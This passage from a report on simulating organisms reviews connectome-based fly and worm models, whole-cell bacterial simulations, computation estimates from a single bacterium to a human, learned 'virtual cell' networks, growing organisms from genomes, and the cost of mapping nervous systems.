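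Training a controller takes much more computation than running one. The Janelia team needed about 10^9 simulation steps to train the walking controller. At 0.1 milliseconds per step, a second of walking takes 10^4 steps, so the training used about 100,000 times as many (own arithmetic). Most of that computation made up for not knowing how a fly's nervous system controls walking. The training would be unnecessary if anyone could read the fly's own controller out of its nervous system.

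### Forty years with the worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Simulating its neurons at the simplest level takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, which any phone can supply.

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011 and is still unfinished, aims to simulate an entire worm. Because a worm has no skeleton, OpenWorm's body simulator represents the soft body and the liquid around it as many small particles that push on one another. This takes more computation than simulating a body made of hinged parts.

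Later models have gone further with particular behaviours. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, joins neurons with realistic shapes to a soft body in a three-dimensional world. Its builders used the measured wiring and tuned the network to match recorded neural activity. The model then moved towards an attractive source in a zigzag, as real worms do. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that embodied worm models now reproduce specific behaviours, though the models are still far from reproducing a whole worm.

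Computation can't be the main obstacle to simulating a worm with 302 neurons. The wiring diagram shows where the synapses are, but not how strong they are or, in most cases, whether they excite or inhibit. Minnick and colleagues also cite measurements in living worms showing that signals don't spread between neurons as expected from the anatomy. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance, outside synapses, and the wiring diagram doesn't include these signals.

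### A fly brain without a body

The fly work begins with a model that had no body. In 2024, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of a fly's brain into a network of about 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They measured, fitted and guessed as follows:

- The number of synapses between each pair of neurons comes from electron microscope images.
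- A machine-learning program predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from the same images, and the transmitter determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.
- Every neuron has the same threshold, leak and delays, which the team took from earlier recordings and models.
- They fitted one number, the voltage change that a single synapse produces. They settled on 0.275 millivolts.

The team then made sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in 1 of 100.

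Shiu and colleagues also compared the model with living flies. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in both the model and real flies, using light in the real ones. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with the experiments.

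A later announcement, which Human Progress reposted, describes this as predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The model did score 95% on the 106-type test, with 101 correct predictions. But most types had no effect, so a model that always predicted no effect would have scored 87% (own arithmetic). Excluding that test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct. That is still impressive for a model with one fitted number, but it measures whether particular neurons and muscles respond, not whether a fly can carry out its everyday behavior.

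Some of the model's errors have clear causes. All its neurons are silent at rest, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. In a real fly, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the fly extend its feeding tube, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory cell, but activating Phantom in the model has no effect. The model also leaves out hunger, most hormones and direct electrical connections between neurons.

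### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts eating. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the project much more modestly as an integration of existing models.

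The brain is the 2024 model, the body is NeuroMechFly, and a separate connectome-based network handles vision. Every 15 milliseconds the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its outputs and moves the body. For example, taste signals activate taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.

A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon reads only a handful of outputs from its simulated brain. Two types of descending neuron control turning, one controls forward speed and another triggers grooming, while the neuron MN9 triggers feeding. Experiments on real flies support these roles, but the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Controllers trained beforehand then move the legs. Eon acknowledges that the visual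 activity is "decorative", meaning it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

Eon Systems compares this with predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go. With this approach, though, the leg movements that make the video look so much like a fly come mainly from the trained controllers, not from the connectome.

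Srinivas Turaga, who led the work on the Janelia fly body, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to NeuroMechFly in this way (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### Flies that play video games

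The connectome in Eon's model covers only the brain. The male fly connectome of 2026 also includes the nerve cord, so a single map contains the path from the eye to the motor neurons that control the leg muscles. By September, hobbyists had used it to make simulated flies that traded cryptocurrency or played *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code he could find and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations don't contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others, so it can hardly be using what it sees. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own connection strengths. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in such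 cases.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* shows why it is hard to build a genuine loop between a simulated brain and its surroundings. The first attempt fed the webcam image into the model fly's light-sensing cells. The signal passed through one layer of the visual system but was lost in the next, and the neurons that should have carried it to the central brain fired 0.9 times a second regardless of the image. These early visual cells signal without spikes in a real fly but fall silent in the model.

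The project gets around this by calculating motion from the video with ordinary software and injecting the result several stages deeper, into neurons that detect movement or approaching objects. From there the wiring works well. An approaching object makes the neuron that triggers escape fire 132 times a second, and motion in one direction makes the left steering neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one twice a second. But the creator chose the strength of the injected signals, and the simulation doesn't use the fly's own wiring for the first stages of vision.

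The simulation has another fault deeper in the brain. Almost any stimulus sets off a loop of about 410 neurons in the smell and memory centres, and these neurons keep firing about 400 times a second indefinitely. Minnick and colleagues found much the same in a model based on the connectome of a different fly, a female. About two thirds of the memory centre's main cells kept firing after the odour had gone.

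They traced the problem to a class of neurons whose excitation in a real fly passes largely through direct electrical connections. The model gives these cells full-strength chemical synapses instead. When the team reduced those synapses to 15% of full strength, a change they could not have worked out from the wiring diagram alone, the memory centre's activity fell to a realistic level.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

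Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a deliberately absurd model with a worm's brain and a fly's body.

The team built a network from the worm's 302 neurons and their connections and kept its parameters fixed. An artificial neural network passes sensory signals from the fly body to the worm's neurons, and a second one turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. The team trained only these two artificial networks, using deep reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs' movements matched recordings of a walking fly.

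The sphinx walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for using six. Brunton and colleagues attribute the walking to the trained network that controls the legs, and write that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's.

The idea comes from a technique called reservoir computing. If a fixed network's activity is varied enough, a second network can learn to pick out and combine the patterns a task needs. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons have varied enough activity to move a fly's legs reasonably.

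The sphinx simulates a fly's walking but emulates neither animal. A fly brain in the same position might produce the same walk, so we can't tell from the walk whether the brain model is good. The same weakness affects any model with enough adjustable parts between the brain and the behaviour, including some that pair a brain and body from the same species. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fly connectome as the structure of a trained controller for a fly body. Its success shows that a controller with this structure can be trained to walk, but given the sphinx, it is unclear how many other structures would also work.

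The three reviewers for the journal *eLife* supported the warning but had several reservations:

- Brunton and colleagues had not run the obvious control. Their claim that a random network would work as well needed a test with a random or shuffled network in place of the worm.
- Walking may be an unusually easy case. Worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's wiring and put it to use. Something like visual navigation might be much harder to get out of a worm.
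- One reviewer disputed that the model is meaningless. A network that turns a simple rhythm into coordinated steps does roughly what a fly's own leg circuits do, and somebody could learn from how it does it.
- The same reviewer asked how the team would have recognised a bad model if they hadn't built it to be bad. The preprint offers no test for this.

Another reviewer added that the warning applies to every heavily fitted model and not only to those trained by reinforcement learning.

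### Testing whether the wiring matters

The missing control is to scramble the brain's connections while keeping the body, the interface and the task the same, and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, researchers can learn little about the wiring from that behaviour. Two teams published tests of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Both used fly connectomes, with no trained networks between the brain and its outputs.

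In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the leg circuits, of about 10,000 neurons each, in the nerve cords of two male flies. They compared each circuit with 30 rewired versions that kept different amounts of its general structure. They tuned three overall settings in the same way for every network and fitted no individual connections.

Of the 30 rewired networks, 9 in one fly and 14 in the other were at least as rhythmic as the real circuit. This supports the reviewers' suspicion that rhythmic movement is an easy test.

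Coordination between opposing muscles, however, did depend on the fly's own wiring. A leg joint bends and straightens properly only if the motor neurons for the two movements take turns. Guan and colleagues scored this from the correlation between the two groups' activity, with 1 meaning perfect alternation. The real circuits scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired networks reached only 0.14 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle's motor neurons tend to inhibit those of the opposing muscle, an arrangement that none of the rewired networks had. Even the real circuits fell well short of perfect alternation, and the experiment did not include a body.

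Minnick and colleagues ran their test in a body. They used Shiu's neuron settings unchanged and connected the network to NeuroMechFly with two hand-written rules, one for the senses and one for the legs. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources:

| Brain | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron's number of connections unchanged | 18% |
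| Memory centre removed | 11% |
| No brain, random walk | 7% |

This is the best evidence so far that a fly connectome can contribute something specific to behaviour in a body. But the contribution is narrower than it appears from the table. The hand-written rule compares the odour on the left and right to calculate which way to turn. The network supplies a single number, which determines whether the fly turns towards or away from the odour, and how sharply.

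In a further test with three sources, Minnick and colleagues replaced that number with a constant. A fly without its memory centre then reached every source in all 20 runs, so the constant was enough to replace more than 4,000 neurons in this test. A rewired fly reached every source in 17 runs. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring turns a smell into a strong "approach" signal and the scrambled wiring does not, but it doesn't show that the wiring can steer the fly.

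The team let the memory centre's output synapses weaken while the simulated fly walked in an odour and received a punishment signal. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour's source. Afterwards, none did, and they turned away from it. In the unaltered network, however, punishment without any odour had almost the same effect, because the memory cells never stopped firing. The flies learned to connect the punishment with the odour only in the version with the weakened synapses.

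The two studies partly answer the reviewer who wanted a way to recognise a bad model. Shuffling the brain can reveal when a model's behaviour comes from its interface, and replacing a signal with a constant can show how little the brain contributes. Both tests are much harder to interpret once training has fitted the interface to a particular brain.

### What nobody has measured

Minnick and colleagues ran each combined simulation of a fly's brain, nerve cord and body on two processor cores. Fly simulations at this level of detail are now limited mainly by gaps in what researchers know about the animal, rather than by computation.

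The same team also tested 15 pathways without the body. The role of each in real flies is known, but only 7 behaved entirely as expected. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to drive the jump muscle's motor neuron, because the two communicate mainly through an electrical connection that the connectome doesn't record. The pathway worked once the team added a connection by hand, equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side, but they had no measurement of the real connection's strength. The chemical synapses are also uncertain. For the memory centre's main cells, this connectome has only about a fifth as many outgoing synapses as an earlier map of another fly.

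Muscles are the largest gap in the simulated body. Vaxenburg and colleagues say that to add them, researchers would have to identify every muscle and where it attaches, model how muscles and tendons wrap around the joints, and record muscle activity together with movement to find out how much force each muscle produces. They expect this to take substantial effort, and parts such as the wing hinge may be too complicated to copy exactly.

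Eon's team doesn't know how a given firing rate in a steering neuron translates into a turn of the body, and suggests recording from those neurons in real flies to find out. Each measurement would replace a hand-chosen number with a known one, leaving less to be filled in through training.

For animals with mostly rigid bodies, the main obstacle to adding a body is a lack of knowledge about the animal. Computation could become the larger obstacle for soft bodies, for accurate air and water, or for a model that follows every cell. Training can make up for many of the gaps in knowledge, as it did for the walking controllers, and that may be enough for an animator or a robot designer. But a researcher who wants to learn how a fly works still needs measurements from real flies.

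## What would it cost to simulate an organism cell by cell, or to grow one from its genome?

The simulated flies in the last section have rigid legs and motors where a real fly has living tissue. A model of every cell would also have to compute how each one feeds, makes proteins and divides, in the gut and muscles as well as the brain. Biologists have simulated whole bacteria this way, so one bacterium is a good starting point for estimating how much computation a whole body would take.

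### One bacterium in 28 parts

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) presented the first whole-cell model, a simulation meant to cover all the known molecular processes of one living cell. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urogenital tract with only 525 genes. No single kind of mathematics suits all these processes, so the model combines 28 sub-models. The metabolism sub-model solves for reaction rates that balance each other, while the sub-models for RNA and protein breakdown treat each breakdown as a random event.

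The sub-models communicate through 16 shared state variables, which hold such things as the number of copies of each molecule, the proteins attached to the chromosome and the shape of the cell. For every simulated second, the program does the following:

1. It divides the available molecules among the sub-models that need them.
2. It runs each sub-model separately, using the values that the others produced in the previous second.
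3. It writes the results back into the shared variables.

The loop repeats thousands of times until the cell divides. This works only if the processes barely affect one another within a second, which the team assumed.

Karr and colleagues tested the model by deleting one gene at a time. Its predictions of whether the cell could survive without the gene matched experiments in 79% of cases. That is only about 6 percentage points better than predicting that every gene is essential, which would be right about 73% of the time because 382 of this bacterium's 525 genes are essential (own arithmetic).

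The errors were useful, though. The model wrongly predicted that cells would die without a gene called *lpdA*, which led the team to a second enzyme that can probably do the same job. The model's processes also use only 44% of the energy that real cells produce as they grow, so either the cells waste a lot or the model leaves out something important.

Reports of how much computation the model needs differ by a factor of about fifty. Nextgov's *To model the simplest microbe in the world, you need 128 computers* (2012) gives 9 to 10 hours on the whole cluster. A later review, *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, also gives ten hours on 128 cores for one cell to divide once. But Karr, Williams and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, give about one core-day (one processor core running for a day) per cell.

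The lower figure is almost certainly right. The 2012 team simulated 3,203 cells on its 128-core cluster. This would have taken 25 days at one core-day per cell, but more than three and a half years if each cell had needed the whole cluster for ten hours (own arithmetic). The ten-hour figure probably describes a batch of 128 cells, one on each core.

If a core of that period could do 10^10 FLOP/s, a core-day is at most about 10^15 FLOP. The real cell takes about ten hours to divide, so the model needs up to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run in real time (own arithmetic). This is a few times the earlier estimate for simulating all of a fly's neurons at the simplest level of detail.

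Fitting the model takes much more computation than running it. The model has 1,462 numerical parameters, such as reaction speeds and the lifetimes of RNA molecules. Trying each parameter at one higher and one lower value, with eight simulated cells each time, would take about 23,000 core-days, or 64 years on one core (own arithmetic), and a real search would repeat this many times. The model's builders found that fitting it directly would take too much computation, so they first fitted an averaged version that takes less, then adjusted the full model by hand.

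### A minimal cell in three dimensions

The 2012 model tracks what is attached to the chromosome but otherwise mostly ignores where molecules are in the cell. Later work includes position and models an even simpler organism, the bacterium JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by synthesising the genome of a *Mycoplasma* species and cutting it roughly in half. According to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, 493 genes and 543,000 base pairs remain. The cell is about 400 nanometres across and divides every 105 minutes.

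The chemist Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has modelled this cell for years. She and her colleagues first built a kinetic model, which follows the rates of the cell's reactions and the amounts of its molecules over a cell cycle. The model's metabolic network is nearly complete. The review *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that gene annotations or experiments support 98% of the model's enzyme reactions, but that it also includes 30 essential genes whose function was unknown.

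In 2026 the group extended this to a spatial simulation of a full cell cycle (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). The program divides the cell's interior into small cubes. Molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes and react only with molecules in the same cube. The program models metabolism with ordinary rate equations and the chromosome as a flexible chain that moves, copies itself and separates into two. The membrane grows around the chromosome as the cell adds lipids and proteins.

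Illinois News Bureau's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the simulated cells' average division time was within two minutes of that of real cells. The model also reproduced measured numbers of ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) and RNA lifetimes. Some of this agreement is less surprising because the team repeatedly checked the simulations against experiments and refined them, and used microscope images of real cells to constrain growth.

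The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports a total of 15,000 GPU-hours for 50 runs of the simulation, or 300 per cell. The team repeated the simulation because chance events make every cell different. Each run took four to six days on two GPUs. Simulating chromosome replication had nearly doubled the running time, so the team ran the chromosome on a separate GPU.

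If each GPU can do at most 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, simulating one cell cycle takes up to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and running it in real time would need up to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s (own arithmetic). This upper limit for a real-time spatial simulation of a single bacterium equals the earlier estimate for all the neurons in a human brain at the simplest level. The GPUs probably worked well below their peak, so the true number of operations is lower.

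### A whole cell made of particles

The Illinois model averages over the behaviour of individual molecules, whereas molecular dynamics calculates the forces between atoms and moves every atom a tiny distance at each step. A step typically covers two millionths of a nanosecond. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) lists recent simulations of the inside of a human cell at this level of detail. They contain 10 to 14 large molecules and cover about 35 microseconds.

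In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) built a model of a complete JCVI-syn3A cell at a slightly coarser level. They used a single bead to represent up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens. The model's 561 million beads represent more than six billion atoms. It includes about 61,000 dissolved proteins, 503 ribosomes and the full chromosome, but four in five beads represent water.

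Despite the title, the team had not yet simulated the cell, and the standard software, GROMACS, had trouble with so many particles. *Whole cell model to probe interactions at many distances and timescales*, from BioExcel, a European centre for biomolecular computing, explains that GROMACS could index only about 179 million atoms and took up to 20 minutes to read a single snapshot. BioExcel has since raised the atom limit and reports a 100-nanosecond run of a scaled-down cell. In *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy*, Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues (2026) built a cell of half the normal diameter with 87 million beads and ran it for one nanosecond to check that it was stable.

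A full cell cycle lasts 63 billion times as long as BioExcel's run (own arithmetic). Stevens and colleagues hoped to reach runs of 10 to 100 microseconds in the foreseeable future, but a cell cycle would still last at least 63 million times as long.

This model can show how proteins collide and cluster in a crowded cell, but a longer run would not make the cell divide. Standard molecular dynamics doesn't let chemical bonds form or break, so the simulated cell has no metabolism and cannot grow. To simulate its life cycle, researchers would have to combine the model with one that handles reactions, such as the Illinois model.

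### Why nobody simulates every atom

Simulating six billion atoms in real time would take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s, assuming 1,000 operations per atom per step. A million leading chips running at full speed would need about 600 years to simulate one division of one bacterium. Stevens and colleagues say that simulating groups of atoms as single beads is about 1,000 times faster, which would cut the time to about seven months (own arithmetic).

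The difficulty is that processes in a cell run on very different timescales. A protein collides with other molecules about every nanosecond, while human cells take hours or days to break down some proteins (Kearney and Flegg, 2025, *Particle-based simulation of non-elementary bimolecular kinetics*). A program that simulates each collision has to take an enormous number of steps to reach the slower processes. The only way to avoid this is coarse-graining, which can merge fast events as well as small parts.

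Enzymes provide a standard example. An enzyme E binds a molecule S to form a complex, which either falls apart again or turns S into a product. A program could simulate each binding, but the bindings are very fast. If they settle much faster than S runs out, one formula can replace them all:

rate at which S disappears = k·e·s / (K + s)

Here e is the total amount of enzyme, s is the amount of S, k is how fast an enzyme works when S is bound to it, and K is the amount of S at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. When S is scarce, doubling it nearly doubles the rate. When S is plentiful, the enzymes are all occupied and more S makes little difference. The program no longer needs to represent the complex, and it can take much longer time steps.

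The formula treats s as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for millions of molecules but not for a handful. The number of molecules fluctuates randomly by about its square root, which is 1% of 10,000 copies but 32% of 10 (own arithmetic). Kearney and Flegg cite measurements from the bacterium *E. coli* in which half of the detected proteins had 526 copies or fewer per cell. A model based on averages can miss events that depend on a few molecules being in the right place, such as the start of DNA copying.

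Simplifying the mixture of molecules can also give the wrong answer. Mathur and colleagues describe simulations of yeast in which transfer RNA, which carries amino acids to the ribosome, drifted through a crowd of either 70 or 4 types of protein. At the same total concentration, the RNA moved more slowly in the simpler mixture, where small proteins replaced the ribosomes and spread the obstacles more evenly. Mathur and colleagues also doubt that bead models reproduce how fast molecules move, since merging atoms into beads smooths out some of the barriers that slow movement.

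These errors are hard to detect with a coarse model alone. The usual check is to simulate a small region in more detail and see whether the results agree, but this can miss effects that appear only in the whole cell. Stevens and colleagues give this as a reason to simulate the entire cell as well as its parts.

### From one bacterium to a body

To scale these estimates up to an animal, we have to account for its larger cells. *Toward scalable whole-cell modeling of human cells* (2016) says human cells contain 100 times as many kinds of molecule as *M. genitalium* and 10,000 to 100,000 times as many molecules in total.

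The table uses the following assumptions (own arithmetic):

- Computation grows in proportion to the number of molecules.
- Every animal cell has 100,000 times as many molecules as a bacterium.
- An adult worm has 959 body cells, including its neurons, and a person has 3 × 10^13 cells.
- Everything between the cells, such as blood and bone mineral, takes no computation.

All figures are in FLOP/s for a simulation in real time.

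| Level of detail | One bacterium | One animal cell | Worm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of molecules (2012 model) | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Molecules in small cubes (2026 model) | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^34 |
| Beads of a few atoms | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 | 10^43 |
| Atoms | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^35 | 10^46 |

At the least demanding level, simulating a worm takes about 2,000 leading chips, and simulating a person takes two chips for every cell in the body. Simulating only the worm's neurons takes 10^7 FLOP/s, about 200 billion times less computation than simulating the whole worm at that level. For animals, going from neurons to every cell's chemistry therefore adds far more computation than adding the mechanical bodies described in the last section.

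The estimates in the first row are probably too high. A sub-model that keeps one count for each kind of molecule takes about the same time whether the count is a hundred or a million. If computation grew only with the number of kinds, simulating an animal cell would take 100 times as much computation as simulating a bacterium. A worm would then need about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or two chips, and a person 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The estimates in the other rows depend more directly on the number of particles, so they wouldn't fall much.

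Most human cells are red blood cells, which have no nucleus and make no new proteins. Leaving out their chemistry would reduce the computation by less than a factor of ten. Letting one simulated liver cell stand for millions of similar neighbours would reduce it much more. This is another case of coarse-graining, and it would miss rare events such as a single cell turning cancerous.

### Cells that a neural network has learned

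A different approach avoids most of this computation by training a neural network on measurements of how cells respond to changes, instead of simulating their chemistry. The phrase "virtual cell" now often means such a network. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released one called State, which it trained on data from about 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million cells that experimenters had exposed to drugs or other changes. Given a group of cells and a change, State predicts how active each gene will be afterwards.

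As this report uses the terms, State simulates the cell's response but does not emulate the cell. It has no parts that correspond to a ribosome or a membrane, and it does not track the cell from second to second. It can predict a cell's response to a drug with very little computation, but its output is a set of gene activities, so it cannot show a cell growing and dividing.

Errors are also easier to trace in a mechanistic model than in a neural network. When the 2012 model wrongly predicted that the bacterium would die without *lpdA*, the team could trace the death to a particular missing reaction and look for an enzyme to fill the gap. A neural network that made the same mistake would contain no reaction to check. But someone who only wants to rank a thousand drugs doesn't need to know the reaction, and there is no mechanistic model of a human cell to use instead of a neural network.

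It is also unclear how much these networks have learned. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several of them on predicting the effects of switching genes on or off. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding the separate effects of two genes to predict their joint effect. They did not test State, but the result still suggests that a model's predictions, like the 79% for the bacterium, need to be compared with a trivial guess.

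Learned models can be useful parts of a mechanistic simulation. Stevens and colleagues needed the shapes of all 452 proteins that JCVI-syn3A makes. They used predictions from AlphaFold2, a neural network that infers a protein's shape from its sequence, so they didn't have to simulate protein folding. Karr, Williams and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut, in which researchers search for good parameters using a statistical model that takes little computation and approximates one that takes a lot.

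### How a gigabyte grows a brain

So far, every model has started with a complete cell. A model that starts with a fertilised egg has to simulate how the egg becomes a body.

The gap between the size of the genome and the size of a table of the brain's wiring is even wider for a human than for the mouse in the first section. The human genome's 3.1 billion base pairs hold about 0.8 gigabytes, and the human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 36 bits, so a list of each synapse's target would take about 450 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even if the whole genome were used to encode wiring, it would have only about one bit for every 16,000 synapses (own arithmetic).

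The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this comparison in 2019 and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". Like Kerstjens and colleagues, he concluded that the genome must encode rules for wiring a brain. A rule might make every neuron of one type grow towards a certain chemical and connect to any neuron of another type that it meets. The same rule works for a thousand neurons or a billion. One extra round of cell division can double the number of neurons without lengthening the genome.

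The size argument doesn't apply to every animal. A worm's 100 million base pairs hold about 25 megabytes, while a list of its roughly 7,000 synapses would fit in about 7 kilobytes (own arithmetic). The genome could easily store the wiring diagram, but as far as anyone knows, it doesn't. The worm's cells divide in a nearly fixed pattern, and its neurons find their partners by responding to chemical signals and to the cells around them.

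This supports Mitchell and Cheney's view, described earlier, that a genome is not a blueprint. In their view, genes shape the paths that a developing organism tends to follow, somewhat as valleys guide water downhill. This would explain why embryos often reach their normal form even after a disturbance. A blueprint shows only what the finished object should look like, so it provides no way to correct a disturbance.

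The amount of computation needed to grow an organism from its genome depends on how many cells the simulation contains, how long they grow and how much of each cell's chemistry affects the result. We can infer almost nothing about that amount from the length of the genome, because even a program of a few lines can run for a year.

### What it costs to simulate growth

Most simulations of growing tissue leave out the chemistry and treat each cell as an agent that follows rules about when to move, grow, divide or die. *Cell populations simulated in silico within SimulCell* describes a recent system of this kind, which researchers can run through a web page. The simulated cells respond to crowding, drugs and growth factors.

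The agents take very little computation. PhysiCell, a widely used open-source program, can grow a virtual tumour of 100,000 to a million cells on a four-core desktop while calculating how oxygen and other substances spread through the tissue. Its running time rises in proportion to the number of cells. In 2025, TeraAgent's developers reported simulating half a trillion simple agents on a supercomputer, about one sixtieth of the number of cells in a person.

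Growing a human body from such agents might therefore be possible. If each cell takes 10^5 FLOP per simulated minute, simulating a full adult number of cells for twenty years would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or five weeks on 10,000 leading chips at full speed. Memory would be a harder limit, because at one kilobyte per cell the body would fill 30 petabytes (own arithmetic).

In these programs, the modeller writes the rules for when each cell divides and what it becomes, so the result would not be a person grown from a genome. In a real organism, a cell's genes, the molecules it inherited and the signals it receives determine this behaviour. To start from DNA alone, a simulation has to compute which genes are active in each cell, how the resulting proteins fold and interact, and how those proteins change the activity of other genes.

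A worm takes about three days to grow from an egg to an adult with 959 cells. Simulating 959 cells for those three days would take up to 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the least demanding level in the table, which needs 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for that many cells (own arithmetic). Simulating them as agents, at 10^5 FLOP per minute each, would take about 4 × 10^11 FLOP. Deriving the cells' behaviour from their molecules, instead of specifying it directly, therefore takes roughly 10^12 times as much computation.

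Even 5 × 10^23 FLOP would take only about six days on 1,000 leading chips. Nobody can simulate a worm growing from its genome because nobody knows enough about how its genes and proteins interact. JCVI-syn3A has about a fortieth as many genes as a worm, yet in 2023 Stevens and colleagues still counted 91 with no known function.

The agent approach becomes much more useful if researchers measure the rules in real embryos. Kerstjens and colleagues did something similar when they simulated mouse wiring from measured gene activity. Measuring the rules means no longer starting from the genome alone, but it avoids most of the twelve orders of magnitude.

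### When a scan is enough

Scanning an existing adult avoids the need to simulate development, but the scan must record, at the chosen level of detail, everything that affects the animal's later behaviour. The fly connectomes in the last section don't do this. For the cell-by-cell models in the table, a scan would have to count the molecules in every cell. No method can do that for a whole animal, so researchers would have to fill in typical values for each type of cell.

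A simulation has to include development when there is no adult to scan, as with an animal with an edited genome that nobody has bred, or the new creatures in a simulated evolution. It also has to include development when growth itself is the subject, as in a study of how a mutation causes a birth defect. If an animal is still growing, researchers could scan it at its present age and simulate only the rest of its development.

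A simulation from a genome can't reproduce a particular individual, because development involves chance. Even genetically identical flies differ in some of their wiring. At most, it could produce a plausible member of the species, much like an identical twin of the animal that supplied the DNA.

Memories are the clearest example of what a genome leaves out. A fly's genome supplies the machinery for learning, such as the synapses in its memory centre that weaken when punishment follows a smell. It doesn't record which smell came before the punishment, because that happened during the fly's life. Similarly, a brain grown from a human genome would be a newborn's, with no language and no memory of any person.

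Someone could try to add the memories by also simulating the person's life. At the simplest level of detail, simulating thirty years of a human brain would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic), which large computing centres could manage. But the simulation would also need a record of everything the person had seen, heard and felt, and no such record exists. Even with that record, small differences in the starting brain would grow over the years, and the result would be a different person with a similar past.

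Only a scan could recover the memories of a particular person or animal. Neuroscientists think the brain stores them largely as changes in the strength and arrangement of synapses, and an electron microscope can show the size and position of a synapse. No one has yet read a complex memory from a preserved brain, so it is uncertain whether size and position are enough or whether the scan must also record the molecules inside each synapse.

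## How much engineering effort does a simulated organism take?

To simulate a particular animal, researchers have to map its nervous system, record its neurons' activity, fit the model's parameters and write the software. More computing power helps with some of these tasks much more than others.

| Work | What it supplies | What takes the time | Does more computing power help? |
|---|---|---|---|
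| Mapping structure | Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Preparing and imaging tissue; correcting the traced neurons | A lot with tracing and correcting, little with tissue and imaging |
| Recording activity | When neurons fire in a living animal | Surgery, microscopy, animals that move | Hardly |
| Fitting parameters | Synapse strengths, thresholds, delays | Finding values that match the recordings | Yes, if the recordings are good enough to single out the right values |
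| Writing software | The simulator, the body and the links between them | Programmers' hours | Yes, through AI models that write code |

### The price of a wiring diagram

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, the worm's in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. The worm's 302 neurons therefore cost about $5 million, and a fly brain of 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million at the zebrafish price (own arithmetic). Progress was slow for most of the time since 1986. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm, the first insect connectome came only in 2023 and covered the 3,000 neurons of a fly larva.

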